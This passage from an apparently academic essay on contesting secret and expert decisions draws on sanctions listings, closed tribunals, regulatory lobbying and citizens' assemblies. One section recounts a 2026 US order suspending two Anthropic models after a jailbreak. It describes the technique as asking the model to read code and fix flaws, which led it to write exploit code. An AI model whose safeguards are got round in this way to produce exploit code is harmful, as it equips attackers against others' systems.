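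By then Kadi was already off the list, because the UN had changed its procedure for reviewing listings. In December 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests for removal, and the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost took up the post in 2010. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, tells the listed person as much of the case against them as those governments allow, and reports to the committee on whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis. Since June 2011, a recommendation to remove someone has taken effect after sixty days unless every committee member rejects it or one of them has the matter sent to the full Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after an Ombudsperson's review.

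Kadi won twice in court while his money stayed frozen, and a UN procedure with no judge ended the freeze after eleven years. The Court of Justice nevertheless held in 2013 that this procedure did not give people effective judicial protection. The court had reason to say this, because the Ombudsperson's full reports are confidential and governments can refuse to share what they know. The court, by contrast, could establish in public that nobody had supported the allegations with evidence. The Security Council would also have had much less reason to create the Ombudsperson if European judges had kept to the deferential approach they took in 2005.

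### Knowing enough to instruct a lawyer

In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered how much a person must know about the case against them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, British law allowed the home secretary to detain foreign nationals without trial if he suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. Detainees could appeal to a tribunal, which also heard evidence they were not allowed to see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, read this evidence and argued for the detainee. But once the advocate had read it, the two could not discuss the case without the tribunal's permission.

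The court held that special advocates can be useful, but only if the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give them effective instructions. If the government says that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he may be able to prove that he was elsewhere, even if he never learns who informed on him. If it says only that he belongs to an extremist network, he can tell his advocate little that would help. The court decided that four of the eleven applicants had not had a fair chance to contest their detention. British lawyers call the minimum that a person must be told a "gist".

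The rule is strictest when someone's liberty is at stake. In *Home Office v. Tariq* (2011), the UK Supreme Court refused to require the government to give a gist of its secret evidence to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. A company that has to withdraw a product therefore could not assume that a court would give it the same protection as a prisoner.

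The test can still help in deciding what a developer ought to know. A general claim that a model threatens security is as hard to answer as an accusation of belonging to a network. The developer's equivalent of an alibi would be evidence that a textbook or a rival model gives the same help as its model, or that a new filter blocks that help. To offer such evidence, the developer has to know roughly which task the model helped with and what officials compared the model to.

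### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government tried something close to the imagined withdrawal in June 2026. On June 9 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners that use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" of Fable, a way to phrase requests that gets around its safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told the administration on the evening of June 11. According to a source at Anthropic, officials phoned the company at one o'clock the next afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. They mentioned a "national security threat" but gave no further details.

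At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), said the company now needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, including some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone.

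The letter gave Anthropic very little to dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but didn't explain what military intelligence use the models made possible. The public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

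The public got most of its explanation from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who posted his account on X. According to the summary in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China of using the jailbreak. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it. If the suspicion influenced the decision, the company was in the same position as the British detainees, because it could not answer an allegation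 it had not been told about.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that it had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, and that every other model the company tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. This evidence is not neutral, because Anthropic was testing its own product and chose whom to show the report to. A neutral laboratory could have repeated the tests quickly, but nobody was responsible for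 asking one to.

Secrecy does not explain the lack of reasons very well. On the day of the order, Anthropic said publicly that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Officials could have put a sentence like that in the letter without helping an attacker much, and left out the exact wording of the requests. If they had intelligence about a Chinese group, they might have had good reason to protect the source, but they could still have told Anthropic that they suspected misuse.

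### What people could do about the order

Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the order. Going to court was harder than for most regulatory decisions, because Congress has exempted export controls from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that provide for public comment and judicial review (statute on GovInfo). The usual duty to give reasons therefore largely did not apply.

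Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued anyway, asking a federal court on June 23 to cancel the order. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Courts can usually hear this kind of claim even when Congress has closed the ordinary route to judicial review. The claim also didn't depend on secret evidence, because the main question was whether letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an "export" when the user receives only the model's answers and not the model itself. Harvard Law Review's essay calls the government's likely reading a considerable stretch, while Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face.

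No court settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped its suit once access returned. An order can therefore cut off users around the world and end before any judge decides whether it was lawful.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, also asked for an explanation. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), sent on June 18, they asked what the factual basis for the order was, whether the department had tested other models by the same standard, and what would lead it to restore access. They offered to hear some of the answers in a classified meeting. This was a sensible way to separate what the public could know from what it could not, but the four members could not change the order by themselves.

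Users abroad had even fewer options. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said that hospitals in the United Kingdom had been using Fable when it was shut off. The hospitals could switch to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, or to another model, or ask their own government to complain to Washington. But nobody had to notify them, hear them or consider what they would lose. They could not easily rely on the American constitution, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under it.

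The order ended through negotiation. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, eighteen days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Lutnick said on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Other developers could not learn from this how to avoid a similar order.

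The need to act fast may justify switching the models off on the first evening without a hearing. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks believed, waiting for a hearing would have been reckless, and even the judges in *Kadi* let officials freeze money first and explain afterwards. But urgency doesn't justify leaving the order in place for eighteen days without a written statement of the danger.

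Since then, the rules have been kept secret as well as the evidence. In August the administration finalised a "voluntary" framework for reviewing advanced models before release, but did not publish it. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to obtain information about the framework and its legal basis (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare. Conner lists which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the unknowns.

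Secret rules are much harder to defend than secret evidence. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish the threshold at which developers face a review. Some developers might then build models that fall just below the threshold, but people also arrange their finances around published tax thresholds, and governments respond by revising those thresholds rather than hiding them.

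### What each remedy gives and what it leaks

Four devices could make such decisions easier to contest:

| Device | What the objector gets | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A gist | An allegation specific enough to answer | The kind of danger, which may tell attackers where to look |
| A security-cleared advocate | Someone on their side who has read everything | Little, provided the advocate is careful when speaking to the client |
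| An independent reviewer with full access | A second judgement from outside the body, but no sight of the evidence | Very little, although one more office now holds the file |
| Delayed publication | The full reasons, usually too late to affect the decision | Whatever is still dangerous on the day of publication |

A gist takes some skill to write. In the imagined case, officials might write that the model helped untrained people complete one stage of laboratory work that they couldn't complete with a search engine, and that testers got past its safeguards within a day. The developer could then rerun the experiment or propose a stronger filter. Attackers would also learn from the gist that the model was worth stealing, and that similar models might be worth trying. Officials could give the developer a fuller version than they give the public.

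A special advocate is a poor substitute when the evidence is technical. A lawyer who reads that 30 out of 100 volunteers succeeded can ask whether the test was fair, but needs an engineer to find out. In terrorism cases, governments hide the evidence from the person they fear. Officials usually don't fear the developer itself, so they could let a few of its vetted engineers examine nearly all the evidence in a secure room. This would help the developer far more than an advocate who can't talk to it, and would be unwise only if officials had reason to think the developer might misuse the information or fail to protect it.

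The hospital could not have its staff vetted every time an order affected it, but its strongest objection is probably about how many scans would go unread and how long it needs to find another system, not about the experiment. It would also need to know roughly how large the danger is and whether the authority considered letting hospitals keep a restricted version, but neither fact would help anyone make a pathogen.

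An independent reviewer matters most to those who cannot see the evidence. The reviewer would need staff who could repeat the tests, since a bad experiment can look convincing in a summary. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes that no restriction should continue without an independently validated finding and a written determination, and that orders should lapse if deadlines pass. Officials who delayed would then lose their order, whereas delay under the June order hurt only Anthropic and its users. But a harmful model might return because an office was slow, so the reviewer should be able to grant a short extension.

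Delayed publication suits flaws that the developer can fix. Anthropic published a detailed account of the jailbreak on the day Lutnick lifted the controls, when the new filter was ready. Instructions for making a pathogen, however, may stay dangerous indefinitely. The authority could still publish the rest of its decision, and a reviewer could check every few years whether the withheld part still needed to be secret.

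### Whether review by proxy is still contestation

When an independent reviewer examines evidence that the objector cannot see, the objector may not be contesting anything. Pettit counts inspectorates as proxies for citizens, but an inspector who reads the secret file on her own initiative is supervising the authority rather than contesting its decision. Her work may even free someone whom the authority has treated unjustly, but that person has played no part in it.

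A developer that receives a gist of the secret evidence can contest the decision. Knowing the allegation, it might reply that a textbook contains the same instructions. The reviewer can then look up the textbook and compare it with the secret answers, a comparison the developer could not make. Without a gist, the developer can only hope that the reviewer thinks of the textbook, so it would depend on the reviewer's diligence much as it already depended on the authority's.

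Review by proxy with a gist is still weaker than an open hearing. People who lose have to trust a judgement they can't fully check, so they need other evidence that the reviewer is independent. The best evidence is a record of rulings against the authority. Most of the UN Ombudsperson's completed cases ended with removal from the sanctions list, which would be surprising if the office simply approved governments' decisions. But the Ombudspersons have worked on consultants' contracts, which give them less job security than judges have. A developer or hospital that knew the allegation, had answered it and then lost before a reviewer who often overruled the authority would have some reason to attribute the loss to bad luck.

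The reviewer must also decide what stays secret, and must read the evidence first. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked to see the accident report. The air force said that releasing it would endanger national security, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the claim without looking at the report. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about the secret equipment on board and much about the air force's poor maintenance of the plane.

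## Who has the means to contest

The widows in *Reynolds* at least had lawyers, who took their case to the Supreme Court. Most people affected by a public body's decision never contest it, and secrecy is seldom the reason. They may not have heard of the decision, or they may have less at stake than a few hours of a lawyer's time would cost. Yackee (2019) points out in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* that American law gives everyone a right to take part in making a rule but guarantees no one influence over it.

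Unequal means to contest are a bigger problem for a republican than for someone who values open procedures for their own sake, who might find them regrettable but tolerable. Pettit requires citizens to share control of government equally. Suppose a chemical company can make a regulator reconsider an exposure limit, but the workers in its plant cannot. The regulator is then under outside control, but only the company's, and the workers are subject to whatever the two settle on. They might even be safer under a regulator whom nobody could influence.

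Inhibitory control makes this worse, because officials learn to anticipate objections from people who have the means to contest decisions. Outsiders never see the plans that officials drop for this reason, so they can't count them.

Equal control means that a good objection should have roughly the same chance of success whoever makes it. Some parties may still win more often than others, since a company with a better argument ought to win.

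### Why five firms fight and 100 million people don't

The economist Mancur Olson explained much of the inequality in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group wins a change in policy, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. In a large group, one person's contribution makes almost no difference, so a self-interested person leaves the work to others. But a member of a small group may gain enough from the change to justify taking on the whole effort alone.

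Suppose a proposed rule would cost five firms $200 million each and save 100 million people $15 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $1.5 billion, a net gain of $500 million. Suppose also that either side could shift the chance of adoption by ten percentage points in its favour by spending $10 million on lawyers and studies.

| | Firms | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $200 million | $15 |
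| Value of the ten-point shift to each member | $20 million | $1.50 |
| Value of the shift to the whole group | $100 million | $150 million |
| Cost of the campaign | $10 million | $10 million |

Any one of the five firms would profit even if it paid the whole $10 million itself. The public as a whole has more to gain, and ten cents from everyone would pay for its campaign. But if every dollar has the same effect, a person who gives $5 can expect to get back less than a millionth of a dollar. On Olson's assumptions, the firms will fight the rule and almost nobody will defend it.

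Pettit described a similar pattern, in which the few people hurt by a new road drown out the many it helps, and gave it as a reason to keep some decisions away from politicians. But the few still have more reason to organise than the many when an expert body decides, and they may face less competition there because fewer people are watching.

Olson's theory is too pessimistic as it stands. Environmental and consumer groups exist, partly because people donate out of conviction rather than for personal gain. The theory also fits some weak groups badly. A worker with cancer has a large stake in the exposure limit but lacks the money and evidence to contest it. The hospital in the imagined AI case has the same problem.

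### Influence on American rules

Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where agencies publish the comments they receive on proposed rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on rules from 1994 to 2001. The rules came from four labour and transport agencies, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group. Businesses sent 57 per cent of the comments, governments 19 per cent, and everyone else 22 per cent. Only business commenters influenced what the final rules said, and their influence grew with their share of the comments.

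Comments arrive only after an agency has published a proposal. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters 2011) also covers the period before the proposal. It examines the files on 90 toxic air pollution limits that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009.

| Average for each rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
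| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups commented on fewer than half. One company official described spending about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, which the company gave to the agency before the agency had really begun its own work. Industry can have this much influence without bribing anyone, because officials can't write sensible limits for machinery they don't understand, and the firms that run it understand it best.

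The EPA changed its proposals in response to just over half of the significant issues commenters raised, and 83 per cent of those changes weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These last figures are uncertain because the law students who classified the changes did not always agree with one another and had no reliable way to separate large changes from small ones. The EPA might also have proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected firms to bargain it down. The figures on early contacts are stronger evidence. The EPA did not have to record those contacts, so its files are incomplete, but the ratio is more than a hundred to one, so even sizable errors would leave a large imbalance.

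The gap between industry and public interest groups was much smaller once a rule was final. Industry alone petitioned or sued over nine of the rules, public interest groups alone over four, and both over seven. The inequality was therefore greatest in private conversations and smallest in formal challenges, which gives some support to Pettit's reliance on courts and tribunals. But Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the same 90 rules.

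Lobbyists have another chance to influence a rule when the White House reviews it before it becomes final. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules at this stage. A rule was more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

*Capturing the Regulatory Agenda* (Walters 2019) is less pessimistic. Walters traced every petition asking three agencies to make, change or repeal a rule between 2000 and 2016. Businesses petitioned more often than others, but the agencies ignored most ambitious requests, whoever made them. They mainly granted small technical changes, which usually helped the firms they regulated. This counts against the idea that business simply controls its regulators. But petitions rarely led to major change, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use them to raise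 new proposals, as the groups in *Massachusetts v. EPA* did.

Differences in wealth matter among businesses too. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act and left regulators to write most of the detailed rules for banks. In a draft paper, *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on those rules. About 12 per cent of commercial banks commented at least once, compared with 2 per cent of credit unions and 0.2 per cent of other non-profit organisations.

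They measured success by counting the words in each comment that matched passages newly added to the final rule. Wealthier organisations did better by this measure, but organisations with more members did not. Campaign donations explained little of the wealthier organisations' advantage, while the legal citations and technical language in their comments explained much more. Matching words do not prove influence, since an agency and a commenter may both have copied from a third document. Steven Rashin, who co-wrote the paper, had found in an earlier study that an organisation's resources made no apparent difference to its success with the securities regulator.

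The inequality is easier to correct if it comes mostly from differences in expertise than if regulators are simply giving way to power. One of the highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group. It pointed out that bank employees could escape limits on their employers' investments, and the regulator extended the rule to cover them.

### Trade disputes between unequal states

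Governments also differ in their means to contest. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets any member complain that another has broken trade rules, and if the two cannot settle the dispute, a panel rules on it. The United States and the European Union have together brought more than a third of all disputes, partly because they trade more and so have more to complain about. But no country on the United Nations' list of the least developed brought a case until Bangladesh did in 2004, nine years after the WTO opened.

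Complainants win most of the cases that reach a ruling, so a poor country that gets that far has a good chance. But many disputes end earlier, in negotiations, and a government that is visibly ready for a long case has less need to fight one. The political scientists Marc Busch and Eric Reinhardt found in 2003 that rich countries won full concessions more often than poor ones, and thought that poor countries' lack of legal capacity explained much of the difference.

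The Advisory Centre on WTO Law opened in Geneva in 2001 to supply some of that capacity. It advises poorer countries free of charge and represents them in disputes at low rates. It helped Peru challenge a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish. Peru won in 2002, and its exporters gained the right to use the name with a further description. The centre also helped Bangladesh challenge Indian duties on car batteries, and India dropped the duties before any panel met. Bangladesh's battery exports were small, and ordinary legal fees could easily have exceeded what the case was worth.

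But lawyers could not supply bargaining power. Antigua and Barbuda, with fewer than 100,000 people, won a case in 2005 against American restrictions on online gambling. When the United States did not fully comply, an arbitrator allowed Antigua to suspend its protection of American intellectual property, up to a value of $21 million a year. The United States would barely notice a loss of that size, and restricting American imports instead could have hurt Antigua's own people. The second state in the imagined AI case could likewise win a ruling against the authority but have no way to make powerful members comply with it.

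### AI companies and the European rules

Leading AI developers are a good example of Olson's small group, because they are few and each has a great deal at stake. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had given European officials a paper the year before, arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The final AI Act does not treat such models as high-risk by default, though it places separate duties on their providers. This is consistent with successful lobbying but doesn't prove it, since some governments also wanted lighter rules for these models.

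The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Roughly a thousand people and organisations later took part in drafting the code of practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. The developers also had their own workshops with the experts leading the drafting because they would have to follow the code, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm had a stake in it too. The developers did not get everything they wanted, and Meta refused to sign the finished code in July 2025.

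The digital industry's yearly spending on lobbying the EU rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. In the United States, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject the companies lobbied on, not just AI safety. They also miss a lot of lobbying. Libgober and Carpenter (2024), in *Lawyers as Lobbyists*, found that exceptions in American disclosure law let many powerful advocates avoid reporting their work on regulators by describing it as legal work.

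The companies disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers who included OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger safeguards. This disagreement lets officials and the public hear arguments that a united industry would have kept quiet. But a group that wants to challenge both companies still has to find its own money and engineers. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that such groups often lack both, and that each challenge takes them more time and money when there is no established procedure for making it.

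### Paying for objectors

One remedy is to pay someone to object on behalf of people who cannot. Many American states have a consumer advocate, a public office that argues for households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. Its staff already know the subject when a case begins. Taxpayers or customers have to fund the office, so Olson's free-rider problem does not arise.

Some evidence suggests that skilled advocates help. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examined 182 cases of rule-making and found that tribal governments and groups from polluted neighbourhoods were among the least likely to get what they asked for. Agencies were more likely to make substantive changes when public interest lawyers raised concerns about environmental justice. The lawyers may have picked cases they thought they could win, so the comparison probably exaggerates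 their effect.

As Yang warned, publicly funded objectors depend on the power they oppose. In California, for example, a group that takes part in an electricity case can recover its costs if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, and the commission that made the decision judges whether it did. A group that needs the money has a reason to avoid arguments the commission will find useless or insulting, which may include the argument that the commission is biased.

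Careful design can reduce this dependence. A law could set the budget by a fixed formula, and a separate body could share out the money. The trade law centre is an encouraging example, because it helped Peru to beat the European Union even though two EU members at the time, the Netherlands and Sweden, had helped to found and pay for it. The centre had several donors, so no single donor could close it over a case that donor disliked. Yang is still right that a legislature could abolish the whole scheme, but it could abolish courts' powers of review in much the same way. Pettit wants contestation in general to be protected by a public ready to resist when a government tries to remove it, and funded objectors need the same protection.

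Having AI developers pay their own critics would be worse. Cohen and Suzor suggest that companies wanting more public participation will need to cover the costs of it. That is sensible for a consultation the company runs, but a group paid by a developer would be a poor choice to contest that developer's model before a regulator. A compulsory levy on all developers, distributed by someone other than the developers, would raise the same money with less risk.

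Advocates can also neglect the people they represent. Dwidar (2021) writes in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* that groups speaking for marginalised people regularly overlook their most vulnerable members. An advocate for "patients" in the imagined case might put all its effort into the hospitals with the most vocal doctors. Members of the group should therefore be able to complain about their advocate, or speak for themselves when they disagree with it.

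### Who may sue, and who gets a meeting

Standing is the right to bring a case before a court. If only regulated firms have standing, officials face lawsuits only from those who want weaker rules. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court heard the challenge because one of the challengers was a state that was losing coastline. It did not decide whether the environmental groups could have sued without a state.

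Wider standing would help such groups, but also companies. In a passage quoted by Wagner and colleagues, the legal scholar Richard Stewart warned in 1975 that fuller rights to take part and sue could make the process much more expensive. That might raise the barriers for people who are poor or badly organised. The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms* argues that this has already happened, because agencies have to answer detailed comments for their rules to be upheld in court, and regulated firms write most of those comments.

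A duty to give reasons lets a small group with a good point force officials to answer it, but a company can use the same duty to overwhelm officials with points. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found organised interests sending huge submissions, apparently to prepare for later lawsuits, while individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information. Wider standing is therefore likely to reduce inequality only if it comes with legal aid.

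Officials could also seek out the people who have not objected. American law already requires this for small businesses. Before proposing certain rules, the EPA and the workplace safety regulator must convene a panel that hears from small firms the rule would affect. The panel is a good model because it meets at the stage when Wagner and colleagues found the greatest inequality. But no equivalent panel exists for the workers who breathe the chemicals or the people who live beside the plant. A legislature could create one, or use randomly selected citizens where nobody can identify the affected group in advance.

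The duty would be useful in the imagined case even though the order is urgent. The authority could keep a list of hospitals and other essential services that rely on widely used models, ask them in advance how long they would need to switch, and contact them on the day of the order. This would take few resources and would not require anyone to reveal how the model helps make a pathogen.

Officials need facts that only companies have, so banning private meetings with them would go too far. Many American agencies restrict private lobbying once they have published a proposal, but much of the bargaining is over by then. A better rule would make officials record every contact, including contacts with lawyers, from the day they start work on a proposal, and publish the list with it. Where the subject is dangerous, they could withhold what people said but still name who attended. The rule could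 also require officials to seek an opposing view before relying on a company's technical claims. The hospital might then learn that the authority had met the developer's engineers twelve times and had never spoken to a hospital, and could say so in its objection without seeing the secret evidence.

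## Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls as checks on experts

Funding objectors helps only people already identified as affected, but a lottery can bring in others. A mini-public is a randomly selected group of citizens who study and discuss an issue before judging it. Pettit's 2004 paper proposed such groups as a remedy for sectional interests, and his recent lectures list citizens' assemblies among the bodies that contest decisions on the public's behalf.

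### How mini-publics work

The two best-known kinds are the citizens' assembly and the deliberative poll. Both go through roughly the same steps:

1. **Selection.** Organisers invite a large random sample of the population. From those who accept, they draw a smaller group that matches the population in age, sex, education and so on.
2. **Briefing.** Members receive material that sets out the facts and the main arguments. People with opposing views normally check it for balance.
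3. **Small groups.** Members discuss the material in groups of about a dozen, often with a facilitator who stops anyone from taking over.
4. **Questions to experts.** The groups agree on questions, and a panel of experts answers them in front of everyone.
5. **Judgment.** An assembly writes recommendations and votes on them. In a deliberative poll, each person privately answers the same questionnaire before and after the discussion, and the organisers report how opinion changed.

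Citizens' assemblies usually take longer than deliberative polls, which often last only a weekend. Ter-Minassian (2025) reports in *Democratizing AI Governance* that France's climate convention of 2019 brought together 150 people for seven sessions over several months and produced 149 proposals. Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to agree on a text, so they feel less pressure to go along with the group, but they can answer only the questions the organisers thought to ask.

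### What a sample can indicate

Pettit values a random sample because it resembles the public, so its views can indicate what the public would want. If 300 randomly chosen people hear the evidence about a new prison and change their minds, the rest of the country would probably have done the same after hearing it. The 300 also don't face re-election, and few of them will have a career interest in the decision.

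How well a sample indicates this depends on its size. Suppose that a proportion *p* of an informed public would support a proposal. In about 95 out of 100 random samples of *n* people, the result will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. This margin of error is widest when opinion is evenly split:

| Members | Example | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | Edmonton's budget panel | 14 percentage points |
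| 150 | The French climate convention | 8 points |
| 300 | The poll Pettit proposes | 6 points |
| 1,000 | An imagined global assembly | 3 points |

If 55 per cent of a 300-person poll supports the prison, then, an informed public might still be narrowly against it.

Real margins of error are wider, for two reasons. First, many people decline the invitation or drop out, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. *Deliberating AI in India* (Serban) describes a national deliberative poll on AI in which 271 of the 570 people in the treatment and control groups completed the final survey. Second, people in the same small group influence one another, so their final opinions are not independent. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* measures how alike opinions within a group are. With groups of 12 and an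 *r* of 0.1, 300 people give as much information as 143 independent ones, and the margin rises from 6 points to 8.

Sample size is a much bigger problem for a global assembly. If an assembly of 1,000 draws its members in proportion to population, a country with 0.5 per cent of humanity, or about 40 million people, gets about five seats, which is too few to indicate what the country thinks. In a single worldwide lottery, that country would get two seats or fewer about one time in eight, and a country of 800,000 people would get none nine times out of ten. Polling 300 people in each of the UN's 193 member states would require about 58,000 participants. A global assembly might therefore indicate what an informed humanity would think, but it could not show whether the people of the hospital's state in the imagined AI case would agree.

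Referendums offer a rough test of whether a sample of citizens indicates what the wider public thinks. In 2017, 64 per cent of an Irish citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the next year 66 per cent of voters repealed the constitutional ban. The two votes asked different questions, so the match is less exact than it looks. In March 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care, even though another assembly had recommended changing those parts of the constitution. The government had changed the assembly's wording, which may explain some of the difference. Voters may also have disagreed with the assembly because most of them had not spent months studying the subject, whereas a sample is meant to indicate what people would think if they had.

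### Deliberations on AI

AI has become a popular subject for these exercises. A case book launched in July 2026 covers more than 80 participatory and deliberative processes on AI from the previous five years, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll that the lab ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. They met online in small groups and questioned experts. Academics and non-profit organisations had checked the briefing for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They were more open to these uses if there were safeguards, such as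 requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action.

The share of American participants who thought AI had positive effects on their lives rose from 38 to 47 per cent during the event. It had also risen in all nine national groups in the forums that Meta held in 2023 and 2024. People may worry less about AI once they know more about it, or the briefings, even if accurate, may have led them towards a company's view of which questions matter. Running the same event with a second briefing, written by the industry's critics, would help to separate these explanations.

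Another Stanford poll, in October 2025, dealt with law instead of products. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado considered the proposals in Colorado's AI act, and that the lab compared them with control groups. This poll is closer to what Pettit needs, though with 52 people the margin of error for Colorado is about 14 points.

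Belgium held a citizens' panel in 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends to discuss what part AI should play in Europe. Negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act by then, so the panel could influence only later policy.

In 2026, California instead invited every resident to join an online discussion. Participants most strongly supported holding AI companies accountable for harm, limiting the damage from AI's use of resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). People who volunteer to discuss AI probably care about it more than most, and organised groups can recruit their supporters. The exercise therefore can't show what Californians in general would think, though these views may well be popular.

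These exercises all gathered opinions for companies or lawmakers, and none examined a regulator's decision. So they are evidence that ordinary people can discuss AI sensibly, but not that such people can check an expert body.

### The Edmonton panel

Edmonton's budget panel came closer to directing officials. The city chose its 49 members in 2009 by random selection, stratified by gender, age, education, income and length of residence, according to *Deciding who will decide* (2013). The council promised to "seriously consider" their recommendations, as Participedia records, but did not give them a share in the decision.

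The philosopher Joseph Heath argues that the panel's call for "a change in thinking" was too vague to guide officials, who would still have had to decide which services to cut and which fees to raise. Such vague instructions can make matters worse by letting officials claim public support for their own preferences.

A later panel in the same city did better. Kahane (2018) reports that after six days of study, 92 per cent of its members urged Edmonton to become a low-carbon city by 2050. That goal leaves much open, including who should pay, but anyone can check whether the city is meeting it. The question each panel was asked may explain the difference. A panel that has to choose between closing two libraries and raising bus fares will give a clearer answer than one that discusses priorities in general, although this gives considerable power to whoever picks the options.

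*Deliberating downstream* suggests another remedy, which is to continue public deliberation while officials put vague decisions into practice. Edmonton could have called its panel back when the draft budget was ready and asked the members whether it matched what they had meant.

### Lafont's objection

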